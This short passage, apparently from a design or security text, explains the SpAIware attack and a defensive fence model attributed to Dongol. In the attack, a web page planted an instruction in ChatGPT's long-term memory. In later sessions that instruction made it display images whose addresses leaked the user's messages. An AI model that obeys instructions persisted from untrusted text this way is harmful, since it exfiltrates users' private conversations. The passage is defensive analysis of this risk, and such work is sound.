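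A new session must also clear everything the model retains from untrusted text. In the SpAIware attack, a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which the software loaded into every later conversation. The instruction made ChatGPT display images whose addresses contained the user's messages. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence that returns the tools at the start of each session fails if it treats the stored memory as trusted. The fence works if it counts loading the memory as reading untrusted text, but the assistant then loses the fenced tools as soon as any memory is loaded.
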